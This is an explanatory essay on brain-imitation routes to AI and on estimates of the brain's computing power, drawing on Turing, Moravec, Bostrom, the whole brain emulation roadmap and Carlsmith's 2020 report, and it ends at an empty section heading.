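# Can AI be built by imitating the brain, and what do estimates of the brain's computing power show?

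## The argument that imitating the brain would produce AI

The human brain is a physical object that reasons, plans and talks. Since the late 1940s, some researchers have concluded that because the brain is a working example of general intelligence, a machine that worked in a sufficiently similar way would be intelligent too. A brain-imitation route is any way of building artificial intelligence (AI) that relies on this reasoning, whether engineers copy a brain cell by cell or use only a few of its general principles. People who find the reasoning persuasive want to know how powerful the machine would have to be, which has led to estimates of the brain's computing power. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a detailed version of the argument that divides the problem into four parts, which can be examined separately.

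### Basic terms

The brain contains roughly 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, and about as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next cell's voltage, making a spike in that cell more or less likely. Modellers often reduce the size of this effect to one number, the synaptic weight.

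In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith treats this basic account as settled science. He also lists signals it leaves out, including chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and possible contributions from the non-neuronal cells called glia. Nobody knows how many of these a model of the brain would have to include.

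Synaptic weights change with activity, and synapses also grow and disappear. Brains learn through lasting changes of this kind, called plasticity. A learning rule is the formula by which a biological or artificial network changes its connections in response to activity, error or reward. Much of perception, planning and language depends on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

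Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating point operations a machine performs per second. A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two decimal numbers. By Carlsmith's figures, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform around 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, could perform around 4×10^17. Writers on this subject count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and Fugaku was between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the chip. A computer's power also depends on whether it can store enough information and move it to the right place in time.

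### Turing, Moravec and Bostrom

The mathematician Alan Turing was guided by the analogy with the brain in his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine" that education organises. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) quote his remark that one type of unorganised machine was about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons.

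Two years later Turing (1950) turned the idea into a plan. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers could therefore write a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and teach it instead of writing an adult mind by hand. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again, in a process like natural selection but faster. He did not think the machine needed a human body, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He thought the main problem was programming and worried less about hardware, because components of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand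 times faster than nerve cells.

The roboticist Hans Moravec took the opposite view about hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his work on computer vision in the early 1970s convinced him that the available machines were hopelessly slow for that one function, let alone for a whole nervous system. To estimate the shortfall, he compared the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with robot-vision programs that detect edges and motion in much the same way. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) then scales the result up to the whole brain.

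*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) combines Turing's plan with Moravec's number. The paper is about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, but its argument depends on first reaching human-level AI. Bostrom says one way to do this is to imitate how the brain functions, which requires sufficiently powerful hardware, appropriate learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. He argues that researchers could plausibly supply all four.

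Bostrom put the hardware requirement at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second and expected computers to pass that range early in the twenty-first century. His figures assume that quantum effects play no functional role in thought, and that simple standardised units can replace real neurons without impairing the performance of the whole. He called the second assumption a good bet but did not claim to have shown it.

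Bostrom was hopeful but less specific about learning rules. Artificial networks of the time mostly used backpropagation, which computes how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Bostrom considered it biologically unrealistic and doubted that it would work in large networks. He thought brains did something closer to Hebbian learning, in which the joint activity of two cells strengthens the synapse between them, though this would need to be combined with at least some form of learning from reward. He guessed that the brain uses very few rules, "maybe as few as two or three", and that neuroscience was not far from identifying them.

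Bostrom considered the initial architecture a harder problem. A newborn's brain already has a structure that its genes specify, and neuroscientists could not say exactly what that structure is or how much of it a model would need. Bostrom said his case would suffer most if they discovered that each mental ability depends on its own intricate inborn circuitry, accumulated over the whole of evolution. He judged this unlikely, mainly because young cortex can take on functions it does not normally perform. He considered sensory input easy, since cameras, microphones and touch sensors would supply it. Robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let the system act on its surroundings and talk to people.

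The brain's existence is good evidence that a system with the right hardware, rules, structure and input will become intelligent, because every healthy child is such a system. But this is not evidence that engineers are close to having any of the four. To argue that they were, Bostrom had to rely on the state of chips and neuroscience in the late 1990s, and he called his estimate that the neuroscience might take another fifteen years "a wild guess".

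### Three routes, by how much they copy

Bostrom's four requirements fit some kinds of imitation better than others. The most literal kind copies one particular brain. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom described how technicians might freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices through microscopes. Software would trace the connections, and programmers would combine the resulting map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large computer. He expected this to require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

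The builders of such a copy must know how that one brain is wired and how each component changes its state from moment to moment, but they don't need to know why the wiring is as it is. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom made this point central to their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They argued that someone could in principle know everything about a brain's parts and their interactions and still have no idea how they produce intelligence. In practice, they thought, the builders would need some understanding to judge which data are relevant. If the scan captures whatever stores an adult's memories and skills, the copy will have them too, and the builders can skip the years of schooling that Turing proposed.

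A generic brain model reproduces a typical human brain rather than a particular person's. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap defines a "species generic" emulation as one that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, and an "individual" emulation as one that also retains most of the original's memories and skills. Builders of a generic model can ignore any one person's exact synapses, but they need to know the typical kinds of cell and the regularities in how those cells connect. They also need accurate rules of plasticity, because a model without a past has to learn everything. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes work on mammalian brains that takes a similar approach. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, so modellers build detailed pieces of cortex by inferring the connections with algorithms.

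The loosest route borrows the brain's principles without copying its biology. Bostrom mostly had this route in mind in 1998, when he wrote of implementing the brain's basic principles without necessarily modelling it realistically. In The Conversation he called the result "neuromorphic AI" and mentioned some principles that were already familiar, such as that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from reward and that it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Builders on this route can ignore cell types, chemistry and nearly all of the wiring. But they need to understand which features of the brain make it intelligent, whereas someone could in theory copy a brain slice by slice without understanding this.

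Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. An emulation at a finer level needs more computing power and more simple data, but less understanding of what the parts do. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants expected an emulation to need an intermediate level, though some thought finer detail would be necessary at first. The coarsest model in their preferred range is a network of spiking neurons, which can treat each cell as a single unit (a point neuron). The next divides a cell into several electrically distinct parts (a multi-compartment neuron), and the finest adds the concentrations of chemicals inside those parts.

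Choosing a level of detail at which to imitate the brain assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level, the details stop mattering to what happens above. Computers have this property, so a programmer can reproduce an old machine by tracking its bits without modeling the currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid lacks it, because nobody can predict the large swirls without following the small ones. If the brain turned out to lack scale separation too, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

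The routes are not sharply separated. In the comments on Katja Grace's online *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a continuum between copying brains in detail and inferring useful principles from them. With a better understanding of the brain, a copy takes less computing power to run, because the modeller learns which details to leave out.

### Simulation and emulation

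In this field, a simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. Whole brain emulation does this for an entire brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons.

Their example is a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not fix this, because the diary contains far less information than is needed to determine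 the state of the brain that wrote it.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally in their Future of Humanity Institute roadmap. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t and I its input. Its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X(t) and functions F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a corresponding state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F and f are also the same function under a one-to-one matching of the two systems' states. A chaotic system cannot even be simulated in this sense, because tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs diverge, and the brain is probably chaotic in places. They therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

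An emulation can still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by comparing the model's predictions with the animal. Human-level AI does not have to be an emulation. A system that performed every human task by unfamiliar means would qualify, and building such a system is the only goal of the principles-only route. Emulation, however, offers a reason to expect human-like behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

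The distinction between simulation and emulation also helps classify current projects, whose names can mislead. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. A model that learned to predict such data would be a simulation. It would be an emulation only if its parts also corresponded to causal processes in the brain.

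### Possible, and first

Whether imitating the brain could ever produce human-level AI is a separate question from whether it would do so before another method did, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

If the brain's activity is a physical process that a computer can compute, then in principle some program can reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this reasoning in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap but add that it does not show that people could build a machine that could feasibly run the program. Even if emulation is feasible, another approach may produce AI first. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that several paths should eventually lead to human-level AI and that nobody knew which would succeed first. He thought that work towards emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. Christiano, in the discussion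 that Grace hosted, likewise thought emulation itself somewhat unlikely, because what researchers learned from the brain would speed up other kinds of AI. But he allowed that a working emulation could arrive suddenly if scanning and computing improved while understanding of the brain stayed poor. Grace compared this to stealing a technology instead of designing it.

Early success with another method would not affect whether brain emulation is possible. A sound proof that emulation is possible would not show when it will be achieved.

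### What a compute estimate contributes

An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s helps determine whether the hardware, the first of Bostrom's requirements, is sufficient, but not whether anyone knows the learning rules or the initial architecture, or can provide the right input.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, objected to the emphasis on hardware. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that existing ideas in AI would be enough even with a billion times the processing power then available. He also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. If he was right on both points, matching the brain's computing power is neither sufficient nor necessary for AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly argues that better hardware can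 compensate for worse software, and vice versa, so the arrival of brain-equivalent hardware alone has no straightforward implication.

Carlsmith claims only that estimates of the brain's computing power, if sound, are evidence that a certain number of FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". The estimates do not give the minimum needed, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. They also assume that the machine has all the memory and internal bandwidth it needs.

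Even within the hardware requirement, FLOP/s measure only the computing power needed to run a finished system. In modern AI, the system must first be trained, which involves running it many times. The total number of FLOP this uses is the training compute. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

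## How many operations per second the brain performs

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power as the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does. They cannot measure the brain's own FLOP/s directly because the brain does not add and multiply decimal numbers. Published estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail the computer must reproduce.

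Carlsmith reviewed these estimates in 2020 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than thirty experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He used four methods. The first counts the events in the brain that a model would have to compute, and the second scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. The third starts from the brain's energy supply, and the fourth from how fast the brain moves information.

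### Enough, necessary and equivalent

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what such numbers mean. Suppose you want to build a bridge and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only example you know is an old bridge nearby. If it is made of brick, you can count the bricks, and if it is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you may end up confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. But you still won't know the smallest number that would work, because you have studied only one bridge.

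Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, and the minimum may be far lower. Paul Christiano told him that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, an estimate of what is enough would also be close to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

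People often ask how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain, but he thinks this question has no clear answer as it stands, just as there is no clear answer to how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. It could mean the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's, or by a system that human engineers could realistically find. Even requiring resemblance doesn't give a single number, because the number depends on which methods we choose to count as brain-like. For example, a program might divide its work between two hemispheres as the brain does, but do the work within each hemisphere in an efficient way that is quite unlike the brain's. Whether to count that program as brain-like is a matter of choice.

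### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method counts how often signals cross synapses and assigns each crossing a cost. Bostrom did this in 1998. He took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, assumed that every synapse carries 100 signals per second, and allowed 5 bits of information per signal:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom put the result at 10^17 operations per second. The calculation treats one bit as one operation by convention. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need that redundancy. His calculation implies time steps of 10 milliseconds. He considered using steps of 1 millisecond, which would multiply the result by ten, but kept the original figure because he suspected that his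 other inputs were too high.

The firing rate does look too high. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and even these may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Every spike uses energy, so the brain's energy use provides a separate check. Carlsmith gives most weight to a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, who used the energy spikes consume to estimate an average of 0.16 per second in the cortex. Even with assumptions that all tended to underestimate the energy per spike, Lennie got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body.

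Carlsmith therefore assumes between 0.1 and 1 spike per second. With those rates in Bostrom's sum and nothing else changed, the answer falls to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15. Carlsmith's own version also allows for uncertainty about the number of synapses, which most sources put between 10^14 and 10^15:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second

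Carlsmith then estimates how many FLOPs a computer would need to model each spike's arrival at a synapse. His low estimate is one FLOP, on the theory that a spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by the synaptic weight, which a computer can model as a single addition. The addition need not be very precise. One study found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. His high estimate is 100 FLOPs. This covers a proposal by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar to use 40 FLOPs to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for other complications. Multiplying the number of arrivals per second by 1 to 100 gives the range Carlsmith takes most seriously, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

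The top of this range agrees with Bostrom's 10^17, but largely by coincidence. Bostrom assumes that synapses fire at least a hundred times as often as Carlsmith thinks they do, but allows only a twentieth as many operations per signal as Carlsmith's high estimate. Many other published estimates use the same multiplication and differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they assume. Carlsmith warns that their agreement is weak evidence, because they would all be unreliable if the basic approach were wrong.

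Learning also requires computation. The simplest learning rules that neuroscientists propose need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP each time a synapse changes. Methods like backpropagation need roughly twice as much computation as running a network that doesn't learn. Both fit within 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike. Some proposals would require more. For example, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has considerably more channels. Carlsmith regards learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

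Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals to add little, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a signalling molecule that diffuses through the tissue to whole populations of cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. Direct electrical contacts between neurons are harder to dismiss, because a model might have to update them every millisecond, and each one would then take as much computation as a thousand ordinary synapses that each receive one spike a second. He discounts them mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

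### What the count may get wrong

This estimate depends most on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a thousand steps per second, such a model needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, so its lowest figure equals the top of Carlsmith's range. Shorter time steps would raise the figure, and parts of the brain work on very short timescales. Neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to changes of less than ten microseconds in the gap between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other. Carlsmith thinks that skipping the idle synapses is an engineering problem, not a limit set by the brain's task. By 2009, IBM researchers had built a large cortical simulation that updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when a spike arrived.

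The count may also be far too high. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the same method to the V100 graphics chip, whose workings are understood. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neurons and synapses may likewise be parts of larger units that do the useful computation. Recordings give this idea some support. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often varies along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests that a model might not have to follow each cell.

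We can't use the chip example to work out how large a correction to make for the brain. It also shows that someone who models the wrong components may leave out what makes the system work. Carlsmith still finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement more persuasive than those to expect a higher one.

### How complicated one neuron is

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. If it has to check every neuron a thousand times per second, this takes about as much computation as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. There are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but each synapse receives a spike at most about once a second.

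The number of operations then depends on how much happens inside the cell. The units in artificial neural networks add their inputs and apply a fixed function to the total. A model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons with 13 FLOP per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations to describe the flow of charged atoms through the membrane, which takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. Carlsmith uses this model for the high end of his range, though he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider it more detailed than the task requires.

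All three estimates treat the neuron as a single unit. But neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, whose branches can also produce spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, the dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. If each branch processes its inputs before passing on a result, one neuron may do the work of a small network.

Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron, in work published in 2021 that Carlsmith read as a 2020 preprint. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a type of cell in the cortex, and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each did this very accurately, explaining 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When they removed the currents through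 NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

The seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to model one neuron. Modeling all 10^11 neurons in the brain this way would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is about 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

| Model of one neuron | Time step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
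|---|---|---|
| Unit from an artificial network | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, one compartment | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 1 ms | about 10^21 |
| Detailed model that the seven-layer network imitates | uncertain | perhaps 10^24 |

The last figure is Carlsmith's very loose guess, based on a report that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model.

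There are several reasons to doubt the high estimate. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper bound and think a smaller one may exist. Their target, matching every spike to the millisecond, may be more precise than the brain needs. Their network also imitated another model rather than a living cell, so the result is only as good as that model. The model is hard to check because nobody can yet record all the inputs to a neuron's dendrites in a living animal.

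Carlsmith points out more generally that needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't show that the neuron can compute everything the network can. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons are powerful computers. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

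Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, offered a reason to expect that modelling dendrites takes little extra computation. A dendrite is a branching tree, and each branch can only combine the inputs that reach it. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model that adds them all and applies one nonlinear function needs 1,000 FLOP for the additions and a generous 10 for the function, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs are divided among ten branches of 100, each with its own nonlinear function, and the cell body adds the ten results and applies a function of its own, the total rises to 1,120. Even if every input had a separate branch, the total would be only about eleven times the original. Consistent with this argument, a 2003 study found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model, against 82% for a single layer.

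But this argument applies only if the model already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike arrives, so a hundred branches that each need updating every millisecond could multiply the total by a hundred. Experts disagreed about the size of the effect. Several told Carlsmith that a few extra compartments per neuron would probably be enough, while the neuroscientist Eric Jonas thought dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude.

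### Molecules and quantum effects

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation attaches a computing requirement to each level of detail. Carlsmith reports these entries:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, each treated as one unit | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
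| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The 2007 workshop participants who favoured an intermediate level were choosing roughly between the second and third rows. Someone who cites the roadmap may quote a range of 10^18 to 10^25 or one of 10^15 to 10^43, depending on whether they mean only the levels that seemed likely or all of them. The entries are rough. Carlsmith points out that, by the table's usual method, a spiking network with 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and a thousand updates per second should need 10^19 FLOP/s, not the 10^18 listed. The roadmap's standard is also stricter than Carlsmith's, which requires only that the computer perform the same tasks as the brain.

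A few writers have argued that the real computing happens among molecules. One estimate based on proteins and another based on microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape, both came to about 10^21 operations per second. The main reply is that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can summarise the chemistry behind them. Much of that chemistry also takes seconds or longer. One estimate allows about 10^6 chemical "computations" per neuron per second, or 10^17 for the whole brain. If each could be modelled with one FLOP, the total would still fall within Carlsmith's range.

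Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that microtubules hold quantum states that the brain uses for high-level thought. If they were right, an estimate for an ordinary computer could be far too low. Bostrom finds the idea implausible, and Carlsmith considers only non-quantum computers.

### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Another method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how many operations per second the computer needs to do it, and scales that number up to the size of the whole brain. This avoids deciding which biological details matter.

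Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain, and he assumed that each one signals edges or motion in a small patch of the visual field. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and people cannot tell separate images apart when they arrive faster than about ten per second. He therefore estimated that the retina needs 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and multiplied, which gave 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

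Researchers disagree about the factor for scaling up from the retina to the brain. Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons, because the retina and the brain differ in structure. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Carlsmith finds factors from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

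It is also unclear whether brain tissue does more computation than the same amount of retinal tissue. It might, because the retina is probably less plastic than the rest of the brain and its signals run mostly in one direction. But Bostrom argued that evolution and learning have probably optimised low-level tasks such as edge detection more than higher thought, so the cortex should, if anything, contain more redundancy than the retina.

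Moravec's figure omits the retina's ability to anticipate motion, adapt to changes in light and signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks would need 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with the 1,000 calculations per second that Moravec allowed. Scaled up to the whole brain, these figures imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

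He takes this as only weak evidence for a high requirement. The networks reproduce spike trains, which may be much harder than doing what the retina does, and nobody has shown that they need to be so large. One of them would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 can identify the main object in ten larger colour pictures per second using half as many FLOP/s.

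Carlsmith uses that same classifier for an estimate based on the visual cortex. It sorts pictures into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, at a cost of about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate he multiplies this by 100, because people still generalise better to unfamiliar pictures, and supposes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

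10^12 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other guesses for the same two quantities produce results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", but his deeper worry is that the comparison may not make sense. He borrows a colleague's question about what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a millionth may not be a safe answer, because the question may have no right answer. The visual cortex also tracks the body's movements, predicts what will happen next and changes with experience, and nobody knows how to divide its capacity among these jobs.

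Still, networks trained only to classify images predict some of the activity of neurons in the visual cortex, so the overlap is unlikely to be negligible. This method would give an estimate much above 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain only if the classifier did about a thousandth of the computing needed to match just 1% of the primary visual cortex, which handles the first stage of cortical vision. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

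### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much an ordinary computer can do with that much power. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. Before an erasure, a memory cell may hold either a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it is in the same state whatever it held before. The cell now has fewer possible states, and because total disorder cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must become more disordered to compensate. The computer must therefore release at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat for each bit erased, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature.

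At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, so the brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg published a higher bound in 2016, which Carlsmith rounds to 2 × 10^22. Sandberg also assumed 20 watts, but he gave the minimum energy needed for an erasure as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The difference is probably due to a slip, because using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693) gives almost exactly that figure.

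To convert erasures into FLOP/s, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. A standard FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, the limit falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Multiplier circuits in current chips also erase intermediate results, about 500 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

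But the brain might not compute the way a chip does. In principle, a machine can do almost any computation while erasing very little information, if it keeps enough to run each step backwards. Carlsmith therefore doesn't treat the limit as a proof. In terms of his bridge, suppose that every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you learn that the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If they built it of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough, but you can infer much less from the mortar if they built it of steel.

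The stronger argument is that the brain shows no sign of using energy this efficiently. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times k × T. One molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 25 times k × T, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the requirement below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Most of the experts who discussed the question with Carlsmith agreed that the requirement is well below the Landauer figure, though Michael Frank, who researches reversible computing, thought the brain might contain some nearly reversible processes.

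The brain's energy supply also makes it doubtful that the brain performs the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s implied by Beniaguev and colleagues' work. If neurons performed that many operations, each molecule of ATP would have to power about ten of them, a hundred times more than the most Christiano thinks credible. The figure more plausibly measures how much computation that kind of network needs to imitate a neuron.

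### Communication

The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not check the numbers. Christiano estimated that the brain sends about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. A V100 GPU moves 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to and from other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. If brains and chips balance moving information and processing it in a similar way, the brain should compute no faster than a V100, or at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

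AI Impacts made a similar comparison using traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a computer follows the links in a large random network. The group treated each spike crossing a synapse as one link followed and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they followed, and at that ratio the brain would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

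The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred because they rely on different machines. Designers balance communication and arithmetic to suit the work they expect a machine to do, and that balance has shifted as computers have changed. There is little reason to think that the brain evolved the same balance as any particular machine.

### How much confidence the estimates deserve

Carlsmith puts most weight on counting signals and uses the other methods mainly to check whether the count is badly wrong. He reached his central figure of 10^15 by judging all this evidence together, not by averaging his estimates. He says he chose the ends of his main range without any strict principle, and he notes that he trained in philosophy, not neuroscience. The experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect low requirements.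 Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for proof that more detail matters, while others start from the brain's complexity and ask for proof that anything can be left out. Because there is so little evidence, their answers depend heavily on where they start.

His upper estimate is more secure than his lower one. The energy argument supports the claim that the brain's tasks need no more than 10^21 FLOP/s, and it holds even if neurons work in ways nobody has yet discovered. The claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough depends much more on whether simple models of neurons and synapses capture what matters. If that claim is right, ten V100s, which together cost about $100,000 in 2020, could supply the arithmetic, though not necessarily the memory or the communication speed between chips.

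## What a brain simulation needs from real computers

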